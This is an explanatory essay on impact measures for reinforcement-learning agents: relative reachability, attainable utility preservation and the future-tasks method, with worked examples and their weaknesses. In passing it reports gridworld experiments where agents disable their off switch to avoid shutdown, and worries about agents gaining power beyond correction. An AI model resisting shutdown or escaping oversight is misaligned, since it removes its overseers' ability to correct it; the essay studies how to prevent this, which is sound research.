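# Impact measures for AI agents and whether they capture what humans care about

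## What is an impact measure, and what problem is it meant to solve?

An impact measure, which some papers call an impact regulariser, is a formula that scores how much an AI agent has changed the world. Designers subtract the score from the agent's reward as a penalty, so that an agent with two ways of doing a job has reason to choose the one that changes the world less. This is meant to prevent harm that the designers forgot to forbid. The idea dates from the early 2010s, and most of the technical work on it is in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward.

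### The vase and the list of harms

*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) introduces the problem with a robot that has to cross a room as quickly as possible, where a vase stands on the shortest path. The robot's reward function, the rule that assigns points to what it does, depends only on whether it arrives and how long it takes. Going round the vase takes a little longer, so a robot that correctly maximises its reward will walk into the vase and break it, even to save a second.

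A designer who foresees that a robot might break a vase can subtract points for broken vases. But *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) points out that there are many other possible accidents, such as shorting out an electrical socket or damaging the walls. An objective that covers only one aspect of a large environment gives no weight to the others, so an agent that optimises it may cause major disruption for a tiny gain.

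The list of harms also gets longer as the agent gets more powerful. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, give the example of a system whose goal is to cure a person's cancer. A sufficiently capable system could do this by killing the patient and destroying every cell in her body. If the designer adds a rule against killing, they then need one against imprisoning people and others to protect people's happiness and liberty, and they can't know when the list is complete.

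Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) formalise this complaint in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. In their model, a designer sends the agent a message of *k* bits about what she wants, and the agent maximises the reward function it builds from the message. The message cannot be shorter than the mutual information between her true reward function and the agent's version, which is the amount that knowing one would reveal about the other. They prove that a safe objective for a highly capable agent requires an impractically large *k*. The proof assumes that competently pursuing an arbitrary goal ends far worse than behaving randomly. Anyone who accepts this assumption has some reason to be interested in impact measures, because simple or random behaviour is safe in the model, and the danger comes from competent pursuit of the wrong goal.

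Researchers call the broken vase a *side effect*, meaning a change an agent makes to its environment that its task did not require. Whether a change counts as a side effect therefore depends on the task. Krakovna and colleagues compare the vase with the eggs an agent breaks to make an omelette. Breaking eggs is also irreversible, but the task requires it, so it is an intended effect. A good penalty has to discourage the agent from breaking the vase while still allowing it to make the omelette.

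Concern about side effects now extends beyond toy robots to language models that operate calendars and mailboxes, some of which delete things without confirmation. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small agents should know what their tools do*, treat side-effect avoidance as a forerunner of their own work on such models.

### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

A *state* is a full description of the situation at one moment, including details such as where the robot stands and whether the vase is whole. At each time step the agent picks an *action*, the environment moves to a new state (sometimes partly by chance), and the agent receives a numerical *reward*. A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing actions in each state.

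Rewards that come later count for less. A *discount factor* γ, between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward that is *k* steps away by γ to the power *k*. Suppose that γ is 0.9 and that the robot earns 10 points for reaching the far side of the room. At the start, that reward is worth about 5.9 points if the robot takes a five-step path through the vase and about 4.8 if it takes a seven-step detour, so the robot gains about 1.1 points by going through the vase.

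Those two figures are examples of *Q-values*. The Q-value of an action in a given state, written Q(s, a), is the total discounted reward the agent can expect if it takes that action now and acts as well as possible afterwards. The first step towards the vase has a Q-value of 5.9 and the first step of the detour has one of 4.8, so an agent without a penalty steps towards the vase. We can also compute Q-values for goals the agent does not have. If an action lowers the best score the agent could get on some other goal, it has changed what is possible in the world, and several impact measures use this fact.

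The last item is the "do nothing" action, or *noop*. Krakovna and colleagues define it as an action with the same effect as switching the agent off for one time step. This is easy to specify in a toy world but can be difficult outside one. Amodei and colleagues give the example of a robot carrying a heavy box, for which suddenly stopping would not be passive.

### Reward minus penalty

With these terms the general form of an impact measure fits on one line. At each time step the agent receives

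$$r(s_t, a_t) \;-\; \lambda \cdot d(s_{t+1};\, s'_{t+1})$$

Here *r* is the ordinary task reward, $s_{t+1}$ is the state the agent's action led to, and $s'_{t+1}$ is the *baseline*, the state against which its impact is measured. The *deviation measure* *d* quantifies the difference between the two states, and the *penalty weight* λ sets how strongly that difference counts against the task reward. (Krakovna and colleagues write β for the weight, and Armstrong and Levinstein write μ.) *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) still uses this form, and its penalty compares the Q-values of the chosen action with those of a baseline action.

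If breaking the vase adds a total discounted deviation of 1 to the formula and the detour adds none, the robot takes the detour whenever λ is above 1.1, because the shortcut gains only 1.1 points. If breaking eggs also adds a deviation of 1 and the omelette is worth 5.9 points, the robot breaks them as long as λ is below 5.9, because its only alternative is to go without the omelette. With λ between 1.1 and 5.9, the robot therefore spares the vase and breaks the eggs, as its designer would like. But it treats the two cases differently only because it gains more from breaking the eggs, so it would also break the vase if the shortcut were worth as much as the omelette.

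Krakovna and colleagues prefer a penalty to a flat prohibition because a large enough reward can outweigh a penalty. A rule that the agent must never make its starting state unreachable would forbid it from making an omelette, however large the reward, because broken eggs can't be restored.

Common choices of baseline are the state in which the agent started and the state the world would have reached had the agent done nothing. A poor choice can push the agent to stop changes that other people make. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes that the baseline in this literature is a reference point for measuring impact, not a standard of good performance. A world in which nobody built the robot can serve well as the baseline even if it is worse than ours.

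Designers must also decide how much weight to give the impact penalty. Armstrong and Levinstein consider the obvious method, which is to start with a weight so high that the AI does nothing and lower it until the AI does something useful. They do not trust this method, because an operator might lower the weight a million times without effect, and the next step might take the system past useful behaviour and into dangerous behaviour. There may also be no safe setting. News that an AI did something could affect economic policy or the future of AI, in which case every action has a large impact and the system must either do nothing or accept that impact. Their partial safeguard is to cap the task reward but not the penalty, so that no achievement can outweigh unlimited disruption.

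### From reduced impact to side effects

Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, described an early impact measure in a 2012 blog post, *The mathematics of reduced impact*. He imagined a "master" AI that writes the code for a "disciple" AI and sends it down a wire, where a random event has a small chance of erasing it. The master's score rises with the number of paper clips, up to a thousand, and falls with any difference between the future the master expects if the code gets through and the future it expects if the code is erased.

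Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objected in the comments that a huge penalty defined over the whole world would tend to produce an agent that exerts a great deal of power. Small disturbances grow, as when a sneeze alters the weather months later, so an agent penalized for every departure from the baseline might deploy nanotechnology across the planet to cancel them out. Another commenter replied that an agent which can gain at most 1 point from its task, and can always do nothing, will never choose a plan with an expected penalty above 1. The reply is sound if doing nothing incurs almost no penalty, but Yudkowsky's point was that this might not be true in a chaotic world.

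A year later Armstrong returned to the idea in *Domesticating reduced impact AIs*, whose title echoes "domesticity", the philosopher Nick Bostrom's word for it. His paper with Benjamin Levinstein, drafted in 2015, gave the fullest early account of the approach. Its baseline is a world in which nobody succeeds in turning the AI on. One of its proposals compares that world with the one where the AI is on, using millions or billions of unrelated variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. The variables don't have to matter to anyone, but they must be so numerous and varied that no AI could seize power without disturbing some of them.

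Yudkowsky thought the goal worth pursuing despite his objections. *Low impact*, his entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, describes an agent told to paint all cars pink. The agent should do so without releasing self-replicating machines that keep going after the last car is painted. He argues that it is hard to teach an agent which parts of the world it must not disturb, because "bad" and "important" are complicated human notions. A list of forbidden effects also fails once the agent acquires a power that nobody considered when writing the list. He hopes that "have fewer side effects" may have a simple core that an agent could learn from a manageable amount of training, but most of the entry explains how obvious definitions fail.

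These discussions were about hypothetical superintelligences, but *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* moved the question into ordinary machine learning. Amodei and colleagues listed "avoiding negative side effects" as one of five research problems and proposed experiments in toy environments. They gave two reasons to look for a general solution. First, side effects are similar across tasks. A painting robot and a cleaning robot should both avoid knocking over furniture, so a penalty learned on one task might carry over to another. Second, side effects are probably bad on average, because they disrupt a status quo that people have arranged to suit themselves.

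By 2017, researchers had begun to treat low side effects and low impact as separate goals. *Low impact versus low side effects* (Armstrong, 2017), written after a conversation with Victoria Krakovna of DeepMind, illustrates the difference with an AI that is working on a cure for cancer when the surface of Venus warms by one degree. If the AI is designed to have *low side effects*, the temperature of Venus should carry a small weight, since people would gladly accept the warming in exchange for the cure. If it is designed to have *low impact*, that temperature should carry more weight than almost anything on Earth, because only an immensely powerful system could heat a planet, so the warming would mean that containment had failed.

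Low impact and low side effects also have different baselines. A low-impact AI can reach its baseline by doing nothing. Armstrong's baseline for low side effects was a world without cancer and without terrible consequences. The AI may be unable to reach that world, and would then have to trade one shortfall against another in ways people might not like or understand. Much of the later research combines the aim of low side effects with the do-nothing baseline of low impact. This makes it hard to avoid the question of how to weight different variables, because a measure meant to protect vases has to give them some weight, while one meant only to detect dangerous power can use variables nobody cares about.

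### The hope and the worry

In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan on the podcast AXRP, Krakovna said that research on side effects pursues "minimalistic value alignment". Human values are complicated and hard to specify, but a general caution against large effects might be easier to capture. An agent with that caution could fall short of what people want and still avoid turning the Earth into paper clips. *Low-impact agency*, a review of the field by Naiff and Goel (2023), describes the same hope that low impact should be an easier target than the full range of human values. If so, designers could get much of the safety without first having to solve ethics.

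An impact measure may not spare designers the task of telling an agent what people care about. Every action changes almost everything a little, down to the positions of atoms, so a penalty on all change is either useless or paralysing. Armstrong and Levinstein accept this and say that they want "no important impact". If that means important to people, designers must still tell the agent what people care about. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) takes this view, holding that an agent must understand the value of everything around it, relative to its objective, before it can avoid harmful side effects. If importance is defined without reference to people, the measure may penalise changes that nobody minds and miss the ones that ruin lives. Filan gave Krakovna two cases for testing any proposed solution. In one, a butterfly flaps its wings and all the weather on Earth is different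 a year later. In the other, an AI deliberately steers a hurricane into a major city. Both change the atmosphere, so a measure defined without any information about what humans want needs some other reason to penalise only the hurricane.

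## How do the main impact measures work?

The main impact measures are relative reachability, attainable utility preservation and the future-tasks method. They score an action by how much it changes what the agent could do next, so breaking a vase matters because nobody can put flowers in it any more, while moving a chair matters little because anyone can move it back. Krakovna, who led the work on relative reachability and future tasks, told the AXRP podcast that all three are variations of the same idea. They differ in which options they count and in whether they penalize gaining options as well as losing them.

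### Why reversibility is not enough

The simplest impact measure penalises whatever the agent cannot undo. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) illustrates what goes wrong with a small test environment called a *gridworld*, a board of squares on which an agent moves one square at a time. The agent has to reach a goal square, and a box stands in the way. The agent earns 50 points for arriving and loses 1 point for every step. It can push the box down into a corner, where the box stays for good, or take a slightly longer path and push the box to the right, from where it can still push the box back.

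The researchers also kept a hidden score, which the agent never observes. It equals the visible score minus 5 points if the box ends up beside a wall, or minus 10 if it ends up in a corner. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), which uses this gridworld to test whether an agent can learn about unstated dangers from experience, reports that the corner route earns 45 visible points and the safe route earns 43, but their hidden scores are 35 and 43. An agent that maximises its visible reward will push the box into the corner to gain 2 points. Leike and colleagues ran two standard learning agents on their gridworlds and found that both learned to collect the visible reward quite well but did poorly on the hidden score. The researchers had expected this because neither agent had a mechanism for avoiding side effects.

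To penalise irreversible actions, we need a number for how easily the agent can get from one state to another. Krakovna and colleagues define the *reachability* of state *y* from state *x* as

$$R(x;y) = \max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma_r^{\,N_\pi(x;y)}\right]$$

Here π is a policy, and $N_\pi(x;y)$ is the number of steps that policy takes to get from *x* to *y*. The discount factor $\gamma_r$ is between 0 and 1, $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over chance events, and the maximum is the value for the policy that gets there best. If the agent is already at *y*, reachability is 1. If *y* is three steps away and $\gamma_r$ is 0.9, reachability is 0.9 cubed, or about 0.73. If the agent can never get to *y*, reachability is 0.

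The reversibility penalty is then $1 - R(s_t; s'_t)$, where $s_t$ is the current state and $s'_t$ is the baseline. Nothing moves in the box gridworld unless the agent moves it, so we can use the starting state as the baseline. The penalty is 0 when the agent can return to the starting state immediately and 1 when it can never return.

It fails because the agent cannot return to the starting state on either route. If the agent pushes the box to the right and then pushes it back, the box is where it began but the agent is on the other side of it. A state includes the positions of both, so this does not restore the original state. Both routes incur the full penalty of 1, so the agent takes the shorter one.

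The same flaw appears in any task that requires an irreversible action. Once a cooking robot breaks its first egg, it receives the maximum penalty, so setting the kitchen on fire would not increase the penalty.

### Relative reachability

Krakovna and colleagues replaced the single question of whether the agent can get back to the start with a count over all states. Their deviation measure, *relative reachability*, is

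$$d_{RR} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{s} L(s), \qquad L(s) = \max\{0,\; R(s'_t; s) - R(s_t; s)\}$$

*M* is the number of states, and $L(s)$ is the reachability that state *s* has lost. For each state, the measure takes how reachable *s* would be from the baseline and subtracts how reachable it is from the agent's current state. If the agent has made *s* easier to reach, the result is negative, and the maximum turns it into 0. The measure then averages $L(s)$ over all states, so gains in some states do not offset losses in others.

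In the box gridworld, this penalty is larger for the route that pushes the box into the corner, because the agent can no longer reach any state in which the box is elsewhere. Pushing the box to the right also makes some states unreachable, but the agent can still reach many others.

The discount factor $\gamma_r$ determines whether the agent is penalized for making states take longer to reach. If it is 1, the penalty covers only states the agent has made permanently unreachable, so breaking a vase that someone could glue back together adds no penalty. If it is below 1, breaking the vase is penalized even if repair is possible, because states with an intact vase now take longer to reach.

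To use the measure, an agent needs a list of states, some knowledge of which states lead to which, and a way to tell what would have happened had it done nothing. In the experiments, the agent learned which states were reachable by moving around. It started by assuming that it could not get from any state to any other. Each move revealed a new link, which it used to update the shortest paths between all pairs of states. A perfect simulator was used to predict the effects of doing nothing. The number of pairs grows quickly, and an environment with a thousand states has a million of them. Krakovna and colleagues say that the exact measure is intractable for anything more complex than a gridworld, and suggest using a set of representative states instead.

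The researchers tested relative reachability in 2018 with agents that learned by *Q-learning*, a standard method that estimates Q-values by trial and error. Each agent played the box gridworld 10,000 times, exploring gradually less over the first 9,000 rounds and not at all in the last 1,000. The researchers tried eight penalty weights between 0.1 and 300 and averaged the results over 20 runs. They rescaled the hidden score so that the safe route was worth 1 and the corner route 0. Agents with no penalty scored 0, as did agents with the reversibility penalty, whichever baseline they used. Agents with the relative reachability penalty scored close to 1.

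For each penalty, the researchers kept the weight that gave the best hidden score. The experiment therefore shows only that some weight makes a relative-reachability agent spare the box, and a designer outside the laboratory has no hidden score with which to choose that weight. The failure of the reversibility penalty is more conclusive, because its weight was chosen the same way and it still scored 0.

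### Attainable utility preservation

Reaching a particular state is a narrow kind of goal. People usually want something that unfolds over time, such as a factory that keeps producing widgets. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) therefore introduced *attainable utility preservation* (AUP), which measures the agent's ability to earn reward.

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) assumes that designers will make mistakes and then correct them. Suppose a factory robot with a faulty reward function wrecks an expensive machine. Even if the designers fix the reward function right away, the robot can no longer do what they wanted without the machine. Ideally, the robot would have preserved its ability to pursue the correct goal, but nobody can write that goal down in advance. AUP therefore has the agent preserve its ability to pursue a set of other goals, in the hope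 that this also preserves its ability to pursue the correct one. The AUP paper points out that abilities tend to go together in everyday life. For example, someone who goes hiking is further from the airport and from most other places they might need to be.

The designer supplies *n* auxiliary rewards, which are goals the agent is not asked to pursue. For each auxiliary reward *i* the agent learns the Q-values $Q_i(s,a)$. Writing ∅ for the action of doing nothing, the penalty is

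$$\text{Penalty}(s,a) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \big|\,Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\,\big|$$

The vertical bars give the size of the difference regardless of its sign. At each step, the agent compares how well it could do on each auxiliary goal after acting with how well it could do after waiting, then adds up the sizes of these differences.

The sum depends on the units in which the designer wrote the auxiliary rewards. If every auxiliary reward were ten times larger, the same action would incur ten times the penalty. To prevent this, the 2019 paper divides by the agent's total ability when it does nothing:

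$$r_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = r(s,a) - \lambda\,\frac{\text{Penalty}(s,a)}{\text{Scale}(s)}, \qquad \text{Scale}(s) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} Q_i(s,\varnothing)$$

where *r* is the task reward and λ the penalty weight. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, simplified this by dividing by *n*, which makes the penalty an average change. They also proved that an action the agent can easily reverse costs little. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the agent can reliably get from one state to another and back in *k* steps each way, then no goal's attainable utility can differ between the two states by more than

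$$\frac{1-\gamma^k}{1-\gamma}$$

When γ is 0.9 and *k* is 1, this limit is 1, while any goal can be worth at most 10. An agent can therefore move a crate and put it back with little penalty.

#### Why gains count

Turner and colleagues penalise an agent for becoming more capable as well as less, which seems odd because nobody minds if it gets better at the goal they really want. They defend the choice with the case of an agent that expects its operators to switch it off. If it does nothing, it will be off, and its attainable utility for every auxiliary goal will be close to zero. If it disables the switch, its attainable utility for almost every goal goes up. A penalty on losses alone would not apply, so the agent could escape correction without being penalised. When gains count as well, disabling the switch is one of the most heavily penalised things it can do.

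They tested this in a gridworld where the agent is switched off unless it disables the switch within two steps. Agents with relative reachability disabled it, as did agents with a version of AUP that penalised only losses. Full AUP agents left it alone, but this took more than the formula above. An agent that waits one step can still disable the switch on the next, so its attainable utility is almost the same whether it waits or disables the switch now. For a single auxiliary goal that gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent stays on, the one-step comparison gives a penalty of only 1, while comparison with actual shutdown gives 250 at their discount factor of 0.996. They therefore had the agent simulate each option followed by several steps of doing nothing, and compare attainable utilities at the end. This requires a model of the environment, and an agent without one still disabled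 the switch at any λ low enough for it to act at all.

But counting gains as well as losses means penalising all change. Krakovna and colleagues, who got a similar result with an off switch, note that this makes it harder for an agent to make changes people would welcome.

#### Random goals and the crate

The 2019 experiments included a version of the box gridworld with a crate in place of the box. For each trial, the researchers generated 30 auxiliary goals, unrelated to crates, by assigning every state a random number between 0 and 1. With λ at 0.67, AUP agents reached the goal without pushing the crate into the corner, while a standard agent went straight to the goal and wedged the crate there. As few as five auxiliary goals were enough. In their 2020 paper, Turner and colleagues used a single auxiliary reward in SafeLife, a far larger and more chaotic environment.

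The crate example also shows how λ can be too high. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 1 and ends the round, after which the agent can earn nothing on any auxiliary goal. Every $Q_i(s,a)$ is therefore zero, the penalty equals the scale, and the agent receives 1 − λ for finishing. With λ at 0.67, it receives 0.33 and finishes, but with λ above 1 it would lose reward by finishing, so it never does. If λ is too low, the crate ends up in the corner again. A workable λ must lie between these limits, and the upper limit in this case comes from how the rounds end, not from the effect on the crate.

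### The future-tasks method

Relative reachability and AUP began as formulas that seemed to capture what people mean by impact. In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) tried to derive a measure from a reason for caring about side effects. Their reason is that we may want the agent to do something else later in the same environment. A robot that breaks a vase while crossing the room can't put flowers in it for tomorrow's dinner. By this reasoning, the broken vase wouldn't matter if nobody would ever use the room again.

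So they add a bonus for keeping later tasks achievable. In the basic version, the agent in state *s* receives the usual task reward plus

$$r_{\text{aux}}(s) = \beta\, D(s) \sum_i F(i)\, V_i(s), \qquad V_i(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma^{N_i(s)}\right]$$

Each possible later task *i* is to reach some goal state. $N_i(s)$ is the fewest steps needed to reach that state from *s*, so $V_i(s)$ is 1 if the task is already done, smaller if it would take time, and 0 if it has become impossible. $F(i)$ is the probability that the later task is *i*. Krakovna and colleagues treat every state as an equally likely goal. The weight β sets how much later tasks matter relative to the current one, so it plays the same role as λ.

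$D(s)$ is 1 when the current task ends and 1 − γ at every step before that. These values stop the agent from getting a larger bonus by delaying the end of the task. If the value of every later task stayed at 1, the discounted bonuses would add up to β no matter how many steps the current task took.

The formula also shows why the reversibility penalty fails. If the only possible later task is to restore the starting state, the bonus rewards only reversibility. An agent whose current task makes that restoration impossible then has no reason to preserve anything else.

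A serious drawback of the basic bonus is that it also falls when someone else uses something up. If a person is about to eat a sandwich, the agent can protect its bonus for later tasks involving the sandwich by taking it away. Krakovna and colleagues prevent this with an imaginary reference agent that did nothing during the current task. Both agents then attempt the later task, and the real agent receives the bonus only once both have completed it. If the real agent needs *n* steps and the reference agent needs *n′*, the bonus for that task is γ to the power of whichever is larger. The reference agent never gets the sandwich, because the person ate it, so the real agent gets no bonus for sandwich tasks whatever it does.

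In a world without chance, this version gives the agent the same incentives as relative reachability. Suppose γ is 0.9, the agent is five steps from a goal state and the reference agent is three steps away. The bonus for that task is 0.9 to the fifth power, or 0.59. Relative reachability would deduct the difference between 0.9 cubed and 0.9 to the fifth, or 0.14. The bonus and the deduction always add up to 0.9 to the power *n′*, here 0.73, which depends only on the reference agent. The real agent cannot change that total, so it raises the bonus exactly when it lowers the deduction. The paper therefore mostly contributes a justification for an existing measure, as Krakovna said on AXRP.

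The experiments repeated the box test. Agents with no bonus or a reversibility bonus pushed the box into the corner every time, and agents with the future-tasks bonus never did. Krakovna and colleagues then tried puzzles in which the agent must collect coins and boxes are in the way. Coins vanish when the agent takes them, so the task itself is irreversible and the reversibility bonus again did not help. With two boxes, agents with that bonus caused two side effects per round, while agents with an exact future-tasks bonus caused none.

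With three boxes, the exact calculation ran out of memory. The researchers had also trained a small neural network to estimate the values, and agents using it caused about one side effect per round, compared with three for an agent with no bonus. But on the simple box test, agents using the same network left the box in the corner in roughly a fifth of rounds. The theory is sound for small worlds without randomness, but these results are weak evidence that an agent could apply it in a large one.

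### A worked example

In a made-up example, a robot earns 1 point for reaching a door, and γ is 0.9. The path through a vase takes 4 steps, so the point is worth 0.9 to the fourth power, or 0.656. The path around the vase takes 6 steps, so the point is worth 0.531. Without a penalty, the robot goes through the vase because that path is worth 0.125 more.

Now give it four equally weighted auxiliary goals: arranging flowers in the vase, watering a plant, switching on a lamp and fetching a newspaper. Assume that the robot could achieve each of them fully at the start, so that each has an attainable utility of 1, and ignore the small changes that come from where it happens to be standing. Breaking the vase takes the flower goal from 1 to 0 and leaves the other three alone. The average change is

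$$\frac{|0-1| + 0 + 0 + 0}{4} = 0.25$$

If we subtract this without discounting it, the path through the vase is worth 0.656 − 0.25λ and the detour is worth 0.531. The detour is worth more when λ is above about 0.5. At λ = 1, the robot would get only 0.406 by breaking the vase, so it takes the detour.

This is the averaged form of AUP, but relative reachability gives the same answer if we treat the four goals as four states, because the only change is a loss. If the robot could glue the vase together in five steps, the flower goal would fall only to 0.59. The average change would then be about 0.10, and λ would have to exceed 1.2 for the robot to take the detour.

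The two measures give different results when an action lets the robot do something it couldn't do before. Suppose the newspaper starts in a locked cupboard, and the only way around the vase is to unlock the cupboard and go past it. The detour now raises the robot's ability to fetch the newspaper from 0 to 1. Relative reachability does not penalize this gain, so the robot still avoids the vase when λ is above 0.5. AUP penalizes the detour by 0.25λ, the same as for breaking the vase. Because the penalties are equal, they no longer favor the detour, and the robot breaks the vase at every value of λ.

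### What the designer chooses by hand

None of the three methods requires a list of forbidden side effects, but each depends on the choice of baseline and on other decisions its designers make before the agent acts.

| | Relative reachability | AUP (2019) | Future tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Options that count | Every state | Auxiliary rewards, random in the tests | Every state, as the goal of a possible later task |
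| Weight of each option | Equal | Equal, though goals with larger rewards count for more | Equal probability |
| Changes that count | Losses | Losses and gains | Losses |
| Penalty weight in the box test | Best of eight values by hidden score | 0.67 | Highest of eight values at which the agent still did its task |

A gridworld has a short, obvious list of states, but in other environments someone has to decide what a state includes. Filan pointed out on AXRP that if a state recorded the position of every air molecule, no agent could return to one. Krakovna replied that the description should be as coarse as possible while still capturing every difference people care about. It should distinguish a green vase from a red one if someone has a preference between them, but it can leave out the molecules. She hoped that an agent trained on household tasks would learn suitable features by itself,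 but she had not tried it.

Auxiliary goals raise the same issue. Random goals worked in the crate example, where the world was very small and each goal assigned a number to every state. For larger settings, Turner and colleagues suggest goals related to the job. A robot that had already learned to handle vases, clean and make widgets could keep those skills as auxiliary goals and be penalized for any action that interfered with them. This is easier than listing every possible accident, but the designer still has to choose which skills to include.

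Weighting the auxiliary goals equally is also a decision. If we add twelve goals that don't involve the vase to the worked example, breaking the vase affects only one goal in sixteen. The penalty falls to about 0.06λ, and λ has to exceed 2 to stop the same robot from breaking it. If no auxiliary goal involves the vase, no value of λ will protect it. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that people value the reachability of some states much more than others. They propose giving each state its own weight and learning the weights from human feedback, but leave this to future work.

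The designer also has to choose λ, the weight on the impact penalty. The future-tasks paper's rule is to take the highest weight at which the agent still completes its task. This improves on the 2018 procedure because it relies only on the reward the designer can see, but it requires a safe place to try out different weights. Krakovna's default advice was to lower the weight gradually, the approach that Armstrong and Levinstein distrusted. She said that a range of values had worked in the box gridworld, so a designer lowering the weight would probably find a good one before it became too small. She added that it was unclear whether this would hold in more complex environments. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* has the system adjust λ while it runs, with a statistical guarantee on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes, though somebody has to specify which outcomes are undesirable.

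## Can impact be measured without knowing what people care about?

Relative reachability, attainable utility preservation (AUP) and the future-tasks method are *value-agnostic*, meaning their formulas contain no information about what humans want. In 2018 Alexander Turner, who devised AUP, gave two reasons for wanting this. First, designers use an impact measure because they suspect that their attempt to teach an agent human values will fail, and a measure that relied on the same teaching would fail too. Second, if a measure could reliably tell good changes from bad ones, the designers would already have solved the harder problem, and they could drop the impact penalty and tell the agent to bring about the good changes.

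The case against value-agnostic measures is that they mostly count changes nobody minds, because there are so many more of them.

### Dust, heat and air

Everything a robot does slightly warms the room, stirs the air and moves some dust. If the auxiliary goals are random and the world is described in detail, most of those goals will be about the positions of dust particles and air molecules.

We can see the effect by enlarging the four-goal example. There, the path through the vase is worth 0.656, the detour is worth 0.531, and the penalty is λ times the average change in the robot's ability to achieve its auxiliary goals. If we replace the four goals with 1,000 random ones, of which one needs the vase, breaking the vase reduces the robot's ability to achieve that goal from 1 to 0, so the average change is 0.001. The robot takes the detour only if 0.001λ exceeds 0.125, the difference in value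 between the two paths, so λ must be above about 125. So far this isn't a serious problem, because the designer can raise λ.

Suppose that ten of the goals require the dust on the floor to stay where it is, and that crossing the room by either path ruins all ten. At λ = 125, the dust adds a penalty of 125 × 10/1,000, or 1.25, which is more than the task's reward. Taking the detour would give the robot 0.531 − 1.25, or about −0.72, while standing still gives it 0, so it stands still.

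Lowering λ gets the robot moving again, but it only moves once λ is below about 60, and at that weight it goes through the vase. No value of λ makes it take the detour. In general, if *v* goals need the vase, *m* goals need the dust and there are *N* goals altogether, the robot takes the detour only when

$$\lambda\,\frac{v}{N} > 0.125 \quad\text{and}\quad \lambda\,\frac{m}{N} < 0.531$$

Both conditions can hold only if *m* is less than about 4.3 times *v*. The total *N* drops out, so a designer can add any number of goals that nothing affects and correct for them by raising λ. The problem is goals that every useful action upsets. With four dust goals for each vase goal, λ works only between about 125 and 133, and with five, no value works. A real floor has more than five specks of dust for every vase in the room. Relative reachability has the same weakness, because once the robot disturbs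 the dust, it can no longer reach a state in which the dust lies undisturbed.

The coarser description of the world that Krakovna recommended would leave out dust and air molecules. But an agent that can't perceive what is in the air will also miss a poisonous gas. Somebody has to decide which invisible things are worth tracking, and the gas is worth tracking because it kills people.

### Butterfly effects

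An action's effects on dust are local, but every action also changes almost everything else a little. Yudkowsky concludes in his Arbital entry that a measure that counts how many things an action affects would give every action the maximum score.

A penalty that is the same for every action doesn't affect which one the agent picks. If two plans earn rewards of 0.6 and 0.5, subtracting the same amount from both leaves the first one ahead. If the designers define doing nothing as having no impact, it might escape the penalty. The penalty can then affect whether the agent acts at all, but an agent that does act gets the same penalty whether it breaks no vases or every vase in the house.

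Measuring how far things move, and not only whether they move, helps less than one might expect because weather is chaotic. Yudkowsky worries that if the air molecules will end up somewhere else anyway, an agent might as well have them end up where it wants. In Filan's pair of cases, the molecules need not travel any further in the hurricane than after the butterfly flaps its wings.

The failure might also stay hidden until late. Early in training, an agent has a crude model of the world in which most actions affect only a few things. The penalty is then higher for careless plans than for careful ones, and the agent passes its tests. As the agent learns more physics, it discovers that all its actions affect everything, and the penalty no longer separates careful plans from careless ones. By then the agent may be too capable for anyone to switch it off.

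People deal with butterfly effects by ignoring them. We don't blame a commuter for storms caused by taking a different road to work, because nobody could have predicted them. An impact measure could likewise count only the effects the agent can foresee. Yudkowsky doubts that this is safe, since it seems to permit releasing a poison into the environment as long as the agent doesn't know whom it will hurt. It would also give the agent a reason to work through processes it can't predict.

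Measures based on the agent's options are less affected by chaos than measures based on physical positions. If one of the auxiliary goals is to put flowers in the vase, breaking the vase makes that goal harder whatever the weather is next year. The futures with and without the broken vase differ in the position of every air molecule, but the measure compares only what the agent can still do in each. This helps only if the auxiliary goals are about vases and not about air.

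### The bucket of water

In both of those problems, harmless changes outnumber harmful ones. Stuart Armstrong's example, which Krakovna retold on AXRP, involves only one change. An agent passing by might knock a bucket of water into a swimming pool. If the water is ordinary, people probably don't care, but if it is some special kind, they do.

The two spills are physically almost identical. In each case, a few litres of liquid mix irreversibly with the pool, so a measure based on reversibility or reachability will penalise both about equally. A more detailed description might show that the liquids differ, but not that one of them is precious. Depending on λ, the agent will either avoid both buckets or knock both over.

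A defender of value-agnostic measures can accept this and choose a λ at which the agent walks round both buckets. Going round the tap water wastes a few steps, which is worth it to save the special bucket. I think this is a fair reply in the bucket example. It fails when the agent can't avoid harmless changes, such as the dust the robot disturbed on either path. If every useful action has side effects, an agent that is cautious about all of them will get little useful work done.

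Krakovna said she wasn't sure how much she liked the example, but she accepted the conclusion Armstrong drew from it, that the measure needs some information about human preferences.

### Objective, safe and useful

Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, stated the difficulty more generally in 2019. He wrote that it is hard for an impact measure to be *objective* (independent of human values), *safe* (able to prevent any catastrophic plan) and *useful* (the AI can still do things worth doing) all at once. Shah thought that researchers working on impact measures were clearly aiming for objectivity and safety but usually said little about usefulness.

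An impact measure can easily be objective and safe if it doesn't have to be useful. If a task's reward is at most 1, a penalty of 1.01 for every action except doing nothing rules out every catastrophic plan without referring to human values, but the agent never does anything. Removing the penalty is objective and useful, but not safe. Depending on λ, the robot on the dusty floor can be safe or useful, but no λ makes it cross the room without breaking the vase.

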